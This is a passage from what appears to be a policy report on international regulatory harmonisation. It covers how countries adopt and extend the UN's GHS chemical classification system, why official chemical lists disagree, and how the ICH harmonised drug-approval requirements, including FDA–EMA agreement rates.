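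Several countries have nonetheless moved to the same edition of the GHS, the seventh. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) reports that Australia completed its move from the third edition to the seventh in January 2023. In the same month, Canada published rules that moved it from the fifth to the seventh, with some provisions from the eighth and a transition period that ended in December 2025. The American update followed in May 2024, and Russia has aligned several national standards with the seventh edition. H2 Compliance's *Globally Harmonised System (GHS) by Country* also places Brazil and New Zealand at the seventh edition, but South Korea at the fourth.

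The seventh edition dates from 2017, and three newer ones had appeared by the time these countries had mostly settled on it. They probably valued agreement with their trading partners more than the latest text. That preference is sensible for an exporter, and it suggests that differences in which edition countries use can shrink without a rule requiring it.

Adoption is faster and more uniform in transport. The UN's model rules already reflect the tenth edition, and the main international codes for sea, air, road, rail and inland waterways changed to match from January 2025. These codes have legal force of their own. The maritime code was mandatory for 166 countries by 2020, according to the United Nations' *GHS implementation*. But the United Nations reports that some countries are slow to update their rules for inland transport, which causes problems when cargo moves from a ship to a lorry.

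### How many countries have implemented it

The latest official figure comes from UNITAR (2025), which reported in March 2025 that the GHS was "still not operational" in more than 120 countries, most of them developing countries or economies in transition. The UN has 193 member states, so at most about 70 had the GHS in operation, long after the target date of 2008.

Countries are still adopting the GHS. South Africa made it mandatory in workplaces in 2022, and Kenya and Ukraine introduced rules based on its criteria in 2024. In mid-2024 UNITAR was helping 11 countries, including Benin and Pakistan, to develop legislation. If all 11 finished and no others did, well over 100 countries would still lack the GHS in 2030, when every government is supposed to have implemented it.

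Many countries with fast-growing chemical industries had not implemented the system, according to the European industry association Cefic's *GHS Implementations report 2019*, so a lack of chemical industry does not fully explain the gap. The countries that have not adopted the system also have little part in writing it. The UN sub-committee that maintains the text has 36 full members, according to a 2025 presentation by its secretary, García Couto's *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work*. Eleven of them, including Nigeria, Kenya and Iran, took no part in its work in 2023 and 2024.

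Governments also haven't settled how to count countries that implement the GHS. The 2030 target comes from the 2023 Global Framework on Chemicals. In November 2025 the number of countries implementing the GHS was still a proposed indicator for that target, according to the Framework's *7th meeting of the open-ended ad hoc group on measurability and indicators* (2025). One group of experts wanted to count partial and full implementation, but the building-block rule makes that hard. A strict count of countries with every block would exclude the EU, which complies with the rule despite leaving out several categories. A loose count would include a country that had adopted a single class in a single sector.

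### Additions that the rule does not prevent

A national system that covers a hazard in the GHS must follow the GHS criteria for it. If a hazard has no GHS chapter, a country can write its own criteria. The EU and the United States have both done so, in very different ways.

The EU added whole hazard classes with Regulation 2023/707. Two cover endocrine disruptors (chemicals that disrupt hormones), one for effects on people and one for effects on wildlife. Each has a Category 1 for known or presumed disruptors and a Category 2 for suspected ones, much like the GHS scheme for carcinogens. The other new classes cover substances that break down very slowly and either build up in living things or spread easily through water.

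The criteria for spreading through water include cut-offs for Koc, a ratio that compares how strongly a substance clings to the organic carbon in soil with how readily it dissolves in the surrounding water. The EU counts a substance as mobile if the logarithm of Koc is below 3, and as very mobile if it is below 2. A substance with a low Koc tends to wash out of soil and into groundwater, from which many towns take their drinking water. Like the 300 mg/kg cut-off, these numbers are conventions, but only the EU agreed to them.

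Companies have had to apply the new classes to all substances sold in the EU since November 2026, and the deadline for the last mixtures is May 2028. The hazard statement codes begin with "EUH" instead of the usual "H", so a trained reader can see that they do not come from the GHS. A Brazilian exporter whose product has no such warning at home still has to find out whether it needs one in the EU.

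The United States added a catch-all with no categories or cut-offs. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2025) requires companies to describe "hazards not otherwise classified" in the safety data sheet, though they don't have to put them on the label. These are harmful physical or health effects that the evidence supports but that don't meet the criteria for any of the adopted classes.

OSHA's catch-all does not cover a chemical that falls below the cut-off of an adopted class, or one that belongs in a GHS category that OSHA left out. The definition gives acute toxicity Category 5 as its example, so the catch-all does not bring the substance at 2,500 mg/kg back into the American system. Without that exclusion, companies would have had a vague duty to disclose hazards in every omitted category, and they would have had to do the work of Category 5 without its clear limits.

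OSHA also covers two hazards by name that are not GHS classes. Combustible dust can explode when it hangs in the air, and simple asphyxiants are gases such as nitrogen that can suffocate people by displacing oxygen. The UN has moved towards OSHA on simple asphyxiants. The eleventh edition of the GHS adds guidance on identifying them, but puts it in an annex on hazards that do not lead to a classification, so a country can use the guidance without adopting a new class.

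The EU's approach is more demanding for exporters because they must evaluate specific properties that other markets' rules do not cover. The American approach is less predictable, since two companies could reasonably disagree about whether an effect is well enough established to report. In principle, a hormonal effect that fits none of the existing classes could also be reportable in the United States, but OSHA would only require the company to disclose it, while the EU would require the company to assign it to a category.

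### How far the UN has moved on the EU's classes

The sub-committee agreed in December 2022 to set up an informal group to consider the EU's classes. A British minister predicted in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* that the work would take several years, and so far that looks right.

The group's main question on endocrine disruptors is whether the GHS needs a new class for them. Many of these chemicals cause infertility or damage organs, and the GHS already has classes for those effects. A separate class would add paperwork and little protection unless the existing classes miss many endocrine disruptors, in which case the EU has found a real gap.

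The OECD began to examine this in 2023. According to its *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2024), its experts planned to start with the best-studied hormone pathways (oestrogen, androgens, the thyroid and steroid production) and then turn to the others. The resulting review, the OECD's *Report on the State of the Science to Address Endocrine Disrupters*, gave the sub-committee a "diversity of expert views" but no agreed recommendation.

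The EU and the United States are now running their own comparison, described in *Closing the EDC in GHS gap* (2026) by HEJSupport, an environmental group that took part in the May 2026 meeting. The EU is choosing a representative subset from more than 600 substances it has already analysed. American and European experts plan to exchange lists and check whether existing GHS classes capture the substances' hormonal effects.

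The choice of substances could decide the result. The Netherlands, which leads the work, said the selection tries to avoid too many chemicals that already have a severe classification, for example as carcinogens or reproductive toxicants. Participants from the United States, Canada and the ICCA questioned the method and stressed that such chemicals belong in the sample where relevant. The fewer of them the sample contains, the larger the gap it will tend to show. Both approaches are honest. The EU's tests whether the GHS misses any endocrine disruptors, but measuring the share it misses requires keeping the already classified chemicals in the sample.

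In May 2026 the group still described its work as an early "gap analysis". If it finds a gap, it could propose further work for 2027 and 2028. On the two-year cycle, the first edition that could contain a new class would then be the thirteenth, in 2029, a year after the EU's last transition period ends. The UN has also been short of money and staff, which led it to postpone the sub-committee's December 2025 session to July 2026, as ICC Compliance Center's *UN Postpones the 49th Session of the GHS* (2025) reported.

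The delay may strengthen the EU's position. By 2029 thousands of products will carry its labels, and European companies will have reason to want other countries to adopt the same criteria. The delay could equally make compromise harder, because the principle that every system must change would require the EU to alter cut-offs that its companies have only just applied.

### Global warming in the eleventh edition

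The UN accepted another European idea much faster. Austria, Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU proposed that the GHS should cover contributions to global warming, according to CIRS Group. The parent committee adopted the change in December 2024, and it appeared in the eleventh edition in September 2025.

Contributing to global warming is, strictly speaking, a new category rather than a new class. The class "hazardous to the ozone layer" became "hazardous to the atmospheric system", with one category for damage to the ozone layer and another for contributing to global warming. The edition also introduces global warming potential, which compares the heat a substance traps in the atmosphere with the heat trapped by a reference gas, usually carbon dioxide.

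The proposal was easier to accept because it tied the category to a list of substances that governments had already agreed on, in the annexes to the Montreal Protocol. That treaty protects the ozone layer and now also restricts some refrigerant gases with a strong warming effect. Carbon dioxide and methane are not in the annexes, so the negotiators did not have to decide how much warming makes a gas hazardous or put a hazard label on carbon dioxide. No such list exists for endocrine disruptors, and the experts disagree about the criteria.

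Global warming also fits only loosely with the idea of intrinsic hazard. The ability to trap heat is a property of the gas, but the warming from one cylinder harms nobody. Governments still accepted the category, perhaps because companies that already track these gases under the treaty have little extra work to do. As with every other block, a country may leave it out.

The rest of the eleventh edition mostly clarifies existing criteria, including those for aerosols and desensitised explosives, and adds guidance on classifying skin allergens without animal tests.

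### Whether the opt-outs were worth their cost

The case for the opt-outs is that the negotiators could not have reached a comparable agreement without them. Transport authorities had no use for cancer categories, and OSHA had no power to adopt environmental ones. If every authority had had to adopt every block, the negotiators would probably have cut the GHS down to the blocks that all of them could accept. For acute toxicity, where the opt-outs allowed a longer scale than most of its users wanted, that would have meant only three categories, ending at 300 mg/kg, and no common classification for a chemical at 310 mg/kg.

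The objection is that differences which looked temporary in 2003 have become permanent. More than twenty years later, neither the EU nor the American workplace rule has adopted Category 5, and the EPA still uses its own scale for pesticides. The United Nations hoped that use would lead to full harmonisation, but governments are neither penalised for leaving out a category nor rewarded for adding it later. Industry considers these differences one of the barriers to trade.

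Both accounts are largely right, but the objection overstates the damage from omissions. Because of the restriction on gaps, countries that apply a class differ only at its mild end, where a missing warning does the least harm. Differences caused by countries using different editions have narrowed as countries moved to the seventh. The more serious failure is that 120 or more countries have no working system. Opt-outs can hardly be the cause, since they make adoption easier.

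Additions threaten harmonisation more than omissions do. An exporter can handle an omitted category by removing a line from a label, but a new class may require new data. The rule also doesn't limit how many classes a country adds or where it sets their cut-offs. The sub-committee can adopt an addition only by consensus, on a two-year cycle, after the country that made it has already bound its own industry to it. It did this quickly for global warming, where a treaty had supplied the list. For endocrine disruptors, EU companies were already applying the new classes while the UN's experts were still choosing which substances to compare.

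## Why the same criteria still give different classifications

Two countries can adopt the same hazard classes, with the same categories and cut-offs, and still classify the same chemical differently. Most GHS laws leave classification to the manufacturer or importer. Some governments also publish lists of chemicals that their own experts have classified, and researchers can compare these lists to see how often authorities agree.

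### Four official lists

*Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System of Classification* (Yazid, Ta and Mokhtar, 2020) compares the lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand as they stood in mid-2018. It covers three hazard classes: carcinogenicity, germ cell mutagenicity (genetic damage that children can inherit) and reproductive toxicity.

Malaysia had by far the shortest list, so the researchers used it as the reference and looked up its chemicals in the other three. They compared 147 of its 229 chemicals, roughly those that at least one of the four authorities had placed in one of the three classes. They counted a chemical as "not classified" by any authority that did not list it. They treated Categories 1A and 1B as one because both carry the same warning.

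| List | Chemicals on it | Legal status | Carcinogenicity: same as Malaysia | Mutagenicity: same as Malaysia | Reproductive toxicity: same as Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 4,251 | Mandatory | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| New Zealand | About 5,000 | Mandatory | 70% | 83% | 73% |
| Japan | 1,407 | Voluntary | 70% | 75% | 46% |
| All four the same | | | 54% | 66% | 37% |

Malaysia's list matches the EU's almost perfectly, but their experts probably did not reach the same conclusions independently. Yazid and colleagues suggest that Malaysia, which has limited technical resources, may have drawn on foreign lists when it wrote its own. If it mostly copied the EU's entries, the study compares three independent lists rather than four.

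The 54% for carcinogenicity overstates agreement in one respect, because 58 of the 77 chemicals on which the four lists matched were "not classified" on all of them. Of the 89 chemicals that at least one authority called a carcinogen, all four lists matched on only 19, about a fifth.

The figures understate agreement in another respect, because of how the researchers counted unlisted chemicals. If Malaysia called a chemical a carcinogen and Japan had never reviewed it, the researchers recorded a disagreement. This may explain part of the low figure for reproductive toxicity. Japan's result differed from Malaysia's on 78 of 145 chemicals in that class, and the other three lists matched on 52 of those. The study cannot distinguish cases where Japanese experts judged the evidence differently from cases where they had not reviewed it.

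The study shows that a company following official GHS lists in four markets could often end up with different warnings for cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction. Its figures can't be generalized to all chemicals, because the sample came from one short list and the category in all three classes depends on the strength of the evidence. Agreement may well be higher for acute toxicity, where a measured LD50 often decides the category.

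### A trial with three chemicals

Yazid and colleagues could not determine why the lists differed, because the authorities did not give reasons in their documents. From 2014 to 2016, the OECD coordinated a pilot project for the UN's GHS sub-committee, which wanted to know how much work a single global list of classified chemicals would take. This project is more useful here because the participants had to argue over each classification in writing. The OECD's *Report on the Pilot Project on Assessing the Potential Development* (2016) describes the result.

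The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) sponsored dimethyltin dichloride, Russia sponsored dicyclopentadiene, and the United States sponsored dibutyl phthalate. Each sponsor gathered the data, proposed a classification for every GHS hazard class, and answered written comments from other countries and industry. The participants settled the remaining issues in one or two teleconferences per chemical.

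They reached non-binding agreement on all three chemicals, but slowly. The work took 18 to 20 months from the selection of the chemicals, including some time spent designing the report form. Reviewers sent in 373 comments, 217 of them on dicyclopentadiene. The sponsors spent an average of 38 working days per chemical, almost 17 of them answering comments and revising, and each reviewer spent about five days.

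At 38 days each, the 4,251 chemicals on the EU's list would take one person more than 700 years, not counting the reviewers' time. Experienced teams would presumably work faster, and many entries would cause no dispute. But at the same rate, even Malaysia's 229 chemicals would take one person about 40 years.

### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause is that classifiers have different data. The GHS encourages them to use existing studies, to limit animal testing, but does not specify which databases they must consult. Yazid and colleagues give the example of N,N-dimethylanilinium tetrakis(pentafluorophenyl)borate, an industrial boron compound. The EU classified it as a suspected carcinogen, among other hazards, while Japan listed it as "classification not possible" because its experts had no data. Japan's list is voluntary, so one Japanese importer may keep the European warning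 while another drops it, and drums of the same compound with different labels can end up in the same workplace.

Companies also own many unpublished studies. The pilot began with the principle that classifications should use public data, but the sub-committee later allowed unpublished studies in some circumstances, because a global list could otherwise have covered far fewer substances. Even published results can be reported in an unusable form. One study of dibutyl phthalate reported skin irritation as 0.54 out of 8, an average over all animals and time points. The GHS criteria require each animal's scores, which nobody can recover from that average.

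Classifiers with the same data can still disagree when studies conflict. For dicyclopentadiene, tests on mice indicated higher acute toxicity than tests on rats. The rat is normally the preferred species in test guidelines, so a classifier could defend either result. Most participants thought the classifier should use the study showing the greater hazard unless there is evidence about which species better represents humans. The GHS cut-offs don't resolve this because a classifier applies them only after choosing which LD50 to use.

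Borderline evidence caused a harder dispute over whether dimethyltin dichloride belonged in Category 1B or Category 2 for harm to the unborn child. As with carcinogens, experts presume the harm in Category 1B and only suspect it in Category 2. The choice affects the label users see, which carries the signal word "Danger" for Category 1B and "Warning" for Category 2.

Experts have to choose between the two categories by judging how convincing the animal evidence is, because no measured value separates them. The evidence is often ambiguous. For example, malformations may appear only at doses that also make the mothers ill, which makes it unclear whether the chemical harmed the offspring directly. The pilot group reached consensus on dimethyltin dichloride, but the OECD concluded that such cases need specialists and can lead to different classifications. Two competent authorities working alone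 could have put the substance in different categories without either making a mistake.

Even when experts agree on the category, they can disagree about the label. Dimethyltin dichloride damages the thymus, an organ of the immune system, and the sponsor proposed a warning about damage to the "immune system". Some participants wanted the label to name only the thymus, because the findings did not show that immunity in general was impaired. Others replied that the public would understand "immune system" more easily.

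The last cause is the date of the review. In 2014 the EU moved formaldehyde from suspected to presumed carcinogen and added a classification for mutagenicity. Malaysia's list, which dates from the same year, differed from the EU's on formaldehyde in exactly these two classes. Malaysia had most likely used an older version of the EU's list, in which case the difference would reflect timing rather than scientific disagreement. SCHC's *As the world turns so does GHS* reports a similar complaint about Quebec's list from members of an American industry forum, who considered it out of date and thought it classified many substances too severely.

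Wells, Schramm and Sica, in *Regulatory list classifications vs. classification based on reliable published data*, classified more than 600 substances themselves and compared the results with official lists from Europe and Asia. Many of their own classifications were more severe. They suggested that the authorities had not considered recent data, had lacked unpublished studies or had given human studies a different weight, but they found this hard to check because most lists give no reasons for their entries. All three worked for SAP, a software company that sells data for safety data sheets and so benefits if customers distrust the lists, but the causes they suggest are much the same as those that came up in the pilot.

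### What became of the global list

UNITAR proposed in 2008 that the sub-committee consider a global list, after finding that four existing lists classified the solvent toluene differently. Australia summarised a survey on the idea in the United Nations' *Proposals from the informal working group on GHS implementation issues* (2010). The governments and companies that responded generally supported a non-binding list, which they expected to help small countries and small firms that lacked experts, and to save others from repeating the same work. But all of them worried about resources, process and governance. Some industry respondents thought governments should pay, and several respondents did not want any one country's list to be the starting point.

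The pilot proved that agreement was technically possible, but it did not produce the political decision. *Developments in the GHS Global List Project* (Baird, 2017), by Edmund Baird, a lawyer at the US Department of Labor, reports that many participants at the next meeting on the subject, in July 2017, wanted to begin work on a list. A few, mainly the European Commission, urged caution, and the sub-committee did not reach consensus.

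The need for a list was clear by then. Baird also reported a comparison between Japan's list and the opinions of ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, which advises on EU classifications. The two had 89 chemicals in common, and none had the same classification in both. That is a stricter test than the one Yazid and colleagues used, because a difference in any one class presumably counted. Some of the differences must come from classes and categories that only one side had adopted.

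Baird's slides do not give the Commission's reasons. One possible reason is that the EU already had a binding list, and companies could have used a differing global entry to argue against the European one. The pilot had also produced a classification that could have changed a chemical's packing group under the transport rules. Countries that accept common criteria can still decide how to apply them to a valuable product. A common list would take away much of that freedom, even if formally non-binding.

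Work on the list continued, but it went back to gathering information. Canada and the United States surveyed governments about their lists and presented preliminary results in December 2021, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on the Globally Harmonized System* (2021). At the same session, Japan reported that it had classified about 3,200 substances and, because it had reclassified some of them, was preparing an English file with only the latest result for each. Seventeen years after UNITAR's proposal, the sub-committee's programme for 2025 and 2026 still included "assessing the possible development" of a list (United Nations, 2025).

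### Titanium dioxide

Unlike the UN, the EU has a standing committee that classifies individual chemicals for all member states. The committee's most disputed recent case is titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines, foods and toys. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) recounts its history.

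In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a Category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment chose Category 2 instead in 2017. The European Commission adopted Category 2 in 2019 and limited the classification to powders with at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across, small enough to breathe in. Manufacturers and users of the pigment then sued.

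According to Chambers' *Titanium dioxide general court strikes down classification as human carcinogen*, the case depended on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats exposed to titanium dioxide dust developed lung tumours. Rats can develop such tumours when their lungs are overloaded with almost any poorly soluble dust, so the committee had to estimate how full the lungs had been, which required the density of the particles. Fine particles of titanium dioxide stick together in loose clumps, which are less dense than the solid material and take up more room in the lung for the same mass. The committee used the density of the solid particles, so it may have underestimated the overload and trusted the study too much.

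The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, finding that the Commission had made a "manifest error" in judging the study reliable and acceptable. France and the Commission appealed. The Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice an independent opinion, sided with them, but the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. It held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, because that was a scientific question. However, it agreed that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors.

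The judges did not find that titanium dioxide is harmless. The General Court had said that the classification also failed because tumours caused by an accumulation of dust do not reflect an intrinsic property of the substance. This is the most important question for the GHS, but the Court of Justice did not examine it because the first error was enough to decide the case.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lists titanium dioxide as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", its Group 2B, which Yazid and colleagues treat as equivalent to GHS Category 2. California requires a cancer warning for airborne titanium dioxide particles small enough to breathe in. The American workplace rule requires the safety data sheet to mention IARC's finding but leaves the classification to each company, so two American suppliers may lawfully classify the same powder differently. Since the annulment,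 companies in the EU have also had to classify the powder themselves.

France and the committee applied the same GHS criteria for carcinogens but disagreed about how strong the evidence was. Both courts found that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the key study. More precisely worded categories would not have settled either point, though a clearer definition of an intrinsic property might have helped with the General Court's other objection.

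### Common reviewers

The EU's procedure did at least give all 27 member states the same classification of titanium dioxide, which applied in all of them until the courts annulled it. A common reviewer can be wrong, and this case suggests that its errors affect more countries than a national authority's do, but companies in different countries no longer get different official results.

Transport also has a common reviewer, because the UN's transport experts maintain a Dangerous Goods List that assigns named substances to transport classes. The international transport codes draw on this list. The transport rules leave out long-term effects, so the list cannot be used to settle disputes over whether a substance causes cancer or harms reproduction.

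For cancer, IARC comes closest to a common reviewer. Yazid and colleagues tested whether authorities follow it and found that the EU's and Malaysia's results matched IARC's for 86% of chemicals and Japan's for 91%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test covered only the 77 chemicals on which the four lists already matched. Of these, 46 counted as matching IARC because no list classified them and IARC had not reviewed them. Among the 19 chemicals that the lists agreed were carcinogens, the EU and Malaysia matched IARC's category on eight and Japan on 12, though several of the mismatches were only between categories 1A and 1B.

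International experts also classify some chemicals under the GHS criteria. The World Health Organization and the ILO publish safety cards on about 1,700 chemicals, and by 2025 they had reviewed about 739 of the cards to take account of the GHS. But governments have not agreed to adopt the classifications on these cards, so an authority that disagrees with one can publish its own.

According to SCHC, some companies label a chemical the same way in all their markets by using the most severe classification they find in any country. This doesn't require a common reviewer, but the warning may be stronger than the evidence supports, and a competitor that interprets the same studies differently can still label the same chemical differently.

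The sub-committee could have turned the pilot into a permanent body. Three chemicals are too few to show that such a body would always reach agreement, and all three agreements were non-binding. But the participants did resolve a dispute between Category 2 and Category 1B that the criteria alone could not settle. Governments created a common body to write and revise the criteria, but not one to classify individual chemicals with results that all would accept. Outside the EU and transport, each authority or company still classifies chemicals for itself.

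## How drug regulators and companies agreed common requirements

The founders of the ICH left approval decisions to each regulator and agreed only on what evidence companies should produce and how they should present it.

### Repeated tests and the founding of the ICH

After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, most industrial countries separately wrote or tightened their laws on testing medicines. By the 1980s, a company that wanted to sell one drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to do similar work three times. ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* gives stability testing as the most urgent case. In these tests, a laboratory stores samples of a medicine at a fixed temperature and humidity and measures how fast they deteriorate, which determines the expiry date. Regulators in each market had their own expectations, so companies ran several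 sets of studies on the same tablets. Rules for testing whether a drug harms reproduction also differed, and every repeated study used more animals.

The ICH began in April 1990 with six founding parties: one authority and one industry association from each of the three regions. The World Health Organization, Canada, the European Free Trade Association (represented by Switzerland) and an international federation of drug makers attended as observers.

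The small size of the group probably helped. The Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013) reports that a workshop speaker attributed the ICH's success to its limited number of participants, their comparable technical ability, and the regulators' commitment to use what they had agreed. The GHS negotiators, by contrast, wrote for every country. On AI, governments face the same choice between a small group and a universal forum.

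The ICH completed nearly 30 guidelines in its first ten years and had 67 by 2021. The letter in a guideline's name shows its subject: Q for the quality of the product, S for safety tests on animals and cells, E for efficacy (which covers clinical trials in general) and M for topics that span the other categories. A few Q guidelines sort solvents and metals into classes, but most ICH guidelines set out tests, methods or formats.

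### The five-step procedure

Any member or observer can propose a topic. The management committee recommends some of the proposals, and the Assembly, which includes all members, decides each June which to take up. A working group of experts then takes a guideline on each chosen topic through five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who signs or votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The working group drafts a technical document | The group's experts, from regulators and industry |
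| 2a | The Assembly confirms that there is consensus on the document | All members, including industry |
| 2b | The Assembly adopts it as a draft guideline | Regulators only |
| 3 | Each authority consults the public in its own territory, and the group revises the draft | The regulators' experts sign the revised draft |
| 4 | The Assembly adopts the final guideline | Regulators only |
| 5 | Each authority puts the guideline into effect at home | Each authority for itself |

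The Assembly tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, it may vote, but only regulators can vote on guidelines and the choice of topics. They must consider industry's opinions in good faith. By 2021 the Assembly had started every topic by consensus.

Industry has more influence in such a body than its voting rights suggest. Its experts help write the first draft, and its associations must join the consensus at Step 2a, so a requirement that companies strongly oppose may never reach the stage at which only regulators decide.

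The ICH recently took stability testing through the procedure again. It issued a draft of a revised guideline, Q1, in April 2025 and published the final version on 26 November 2026, according to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The last two stages before implementation took about 19 months, on a subject the members had been discussing since 1990.

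### How a guideline takes effect

A guideline that has passed Step 4 has no legal force until an authority gives it some. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopts it as a European guideline, and Japan's health ministry issues it as an administrative notice. Companies can still argue for a different approach, as they can with the FDA's guidance documents.

Companies can lawfully ignore a guideline, but few want to. If they do, a reviewer may ask for the missing study a year after they have applied for approval, when a delay costs most.

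Other laws have also made some ICH standards compulsory. EU legislation, for example, prescribes the ICH's format for applications, and the FDA requires most companies to use the electronic version. A format is easy to make compulsory because an authority that requires it remains just as free to refuse the drug.

### The Common Technical Document

An application to sell a new medicine can run to hundreds of thousands of pages. Before 2000, a company that had finished its studies still had to rearrange and partly rewrite them for each authority. The ICH then agreed on the Common Technical Document, which has four common modules and a regional one:

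- Module 1 holds regional documents, such as application forms and the proposed wording of the label.
- Module 2 contains summaries and overviews of everything that follows.
- Module 3 covers quality: what the medicine contains, how the company makes it and how long it keeps.
- Module 4 contains the reports of studies on animals and cells.
- Module 5 contains the reports of studies on people.

The format specifies numbered sections, so stability results for the finished product belong in section 3.2.P.8 whether the application goes to the European, Japanese or US regulator. In 2003 the ICH added a standard for submitting the whole application electronically.

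Each region decides what goes into Module 1, which, strictly speaking, is not part of the common document. Much of the content follows from domestic law. The EU asks for a plan for managing the medicine's risks and an assessment of its effect on the environment, while the United States asks for statements about patents. The ICH could not have harmonised these requirements without asking legislatures to change laws that had little to do with testing medicines, so it put them in a separate module.

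Even in the common modules, the authorities agreed on where the evidence goes but not on how many trials a company must run or how large a benefit must be. They also use the file differently. The FDA requires data on individual patients so that its staff can rerun the analyses, while the EMA has mostly worked from the company's own analyses.

The ICH also maintains a medical dictionary, MedDRA, so that doctors' reports of a "heart attack" and a "myocardial infarction" are filed under the same term. By 2021 more than 6,000 organisations in over 125 countries used it. Of the five things that an agreement can harmonise, the dictionary and the Common Technical Document both harmonise vocabulary, though the Common Technical Document would be of little use if other guidelines had not also made the test methods similar.

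### Guideline E5 and bridging studies

Tablets stored at 25 °C should give the same test results in any laboratory. Regulators were less willing to assume this of clinical trials, because people differ in their genes, diets and medical care. Japan in particular wanted evidence from Japanese patients. In 1998 the ICH agreed on guideline E5, a procedure for deciding when foreign data are enough, because a rule requiring every authority to accept every foreign trial would probably have failed.

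Under E5, the regulator first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards, for example on design and what they measured. It then considers whether the medicine is likely to act differently in its own population. E5 divides the possible causes into intrinsic factors, such as genetics and body weight, and extrinsic ones, such as diet and how doctors treat the disease. If the regulator still has doubts, it can ask for a bridging study, a further study in its own region to test whether the foreign results apply there.

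The size of a bridging study depends on how much doubt there is that foreign trial results apply to the new population. For example, a drug might be cleared by a liver enzyme called CYP2C19 and be toxic just above its effective dose. A slow form of this enzyme is more common in East Asia than in Europe, and a standard European dose could build up to a harmful level in people who inherit it. A short study of blood levels and effects in Japanese volunteers might be enough to set the dose for Japan. If Japanese doctors also treated the disease with different companion drugs, the regulator could reasonably want a full clinical trial. A drug that the body barely metabolises, with a wide margin between effective and toxic doses, might need no bridging study.

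E5 reduced duplication but did not end it. It gives regulators a common list of questions but does not specify how large a difference between populations must be to justify a new study, so two careful regulators can go through the same list and reach different answers. A bridging study that turns out to have been unnecessary is the kind of repetition that the ICH set out to remove.

Companies can now avoid much of the problem by recruiting patients from several regions into one trial. According to the trade magazine The Medicine Maker, Japan first agreed in 2008 to consider data from global trials in all drug applications, provided that the safety studies included Japanese patients. In 2017 the ICH adopted E17, a guideline on planning such trials. Companies using this approach still test drugs in Japanese patients, but they include them from the start instead of in a later study.

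The difference is still visible in recent decisions. In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026) examined 36 cancer drug approvals that the FDA had granted on early evidence, before any other agency, from 2019 to 2023. By January 2025, 28 had received approval through the EMA's process, 20 in Australia and 15 in Japan. Japan used its ordinary approval route for 14 of its 15 and relied on separate analyses for its own population. Japan did not necessarily reject the other 21, because companies may not have applied there.

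### How often the FDA and the EMA agree

If the two agencies receive largely the same file, differences between their decisions show how much the file leaves open. Kashoki and colleagues (2019), a team of officials from both agencies, looked for such differences in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016*. They compared the outcomes of 107 applications for new medicines. Most of their information came from the reviews that the agencies publish, which give the reasons for each decision, as EMA explains. (In the EU, the EMA recommends and the European Commission formally decides.)

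The FDA and EMA reached the same first decision in 91% of cases. Paquet's legal commentary on the study reports that this rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination. Most of the early differences were FDA refusals that the agency later reversed. An exception was the myeloma drug ixazomib, which the FDA approved early and Europe approved late. According to RAPS, the agencies still disagreed at the end on only two drugs, the fertility treatment corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, which treats a muscle-wasting disease. The EMA had supported approval of both drugs, and the FDA had approved neither. The EU declined to renew ataluren's authorisation in 2025.

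The agencies disagreed mainly because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked. Sometimes they had also seen different data. FDAnews' *FDA and EMA on the Same Page for Most Drug Approval Decisions* reports that companies that applied to the FDA first often had more mature results by the time they applied to the EMA. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for cancer drugs. Companies applied to the EMA a median of only 27 days after the FDA, but the data behind the EMA's decisions extended a median of 136 days later, so even a common application can change during review.

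The 98% agreement is a real result, but agencies approve most of the applications that reach a decision, and this alone produces a lot of agreement. Two agencies that each approved 90% of applications at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The study also can't show how much of the agreement is due to the ICH, because it has no comparison with the years before 1990. Some of it may come from the agencies' experts meeting regularly in joint groups, and both agencies would probably approve a drug that works well, whatever the format of the application.

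The FDA and EMA agree much less often on which promising drugs should get extra help at an early stage, a question with a less predictable answer. Their schemes for this are called Breakthrough Therapy at the FDA and PRIME at the EMA. *Considering Global Development* compares the outcomes of 176 requests that companies made to both agencies, including requests under a similar FDA scheme for cell and gene therapies. The agencies agreed on 63.6% of them. Each agency granted roughly half of the requests, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance.

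Differences in the data that companies submitted explain few of these splits. Excluding the cell and gene scheme, there were 58 split outcomes, and the company had sent the two agencies different data in only seven of them. The agencies' policies for their schemes explained 13 of the others, and differences in the treatments already available explained four. In many of the remaining cases, the two agencies presumably looked at the same early results and one was more impressed by them.

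An agency approves a drug for an indication, meaning a particular disease in particular patients. Of 134 drugs that the FDA, the EMA and the Swiss agency all approved between 2007 and 2016, more than three-quarters had indications that differed between agencies, according to RAPS's *FDA Approves Drugs Before EMA and Swissmedic, Comparison Finds*. Kashoki and colleagues would have counted such a drug as an agreement on approval, even if one agency allowed it for all patients and another only after other treatments had failed.

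*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) reports that between 2013 and 2023 both agencies approved 347 new drugs, the FDA alone approved 185 and the EMA alone approved 42. These figures don't measure how often the agencies disagreed, because some companies apply in only one region, and 43 of the 185 FDA-only approvals date from 2023, when a European decision may still have been pending.

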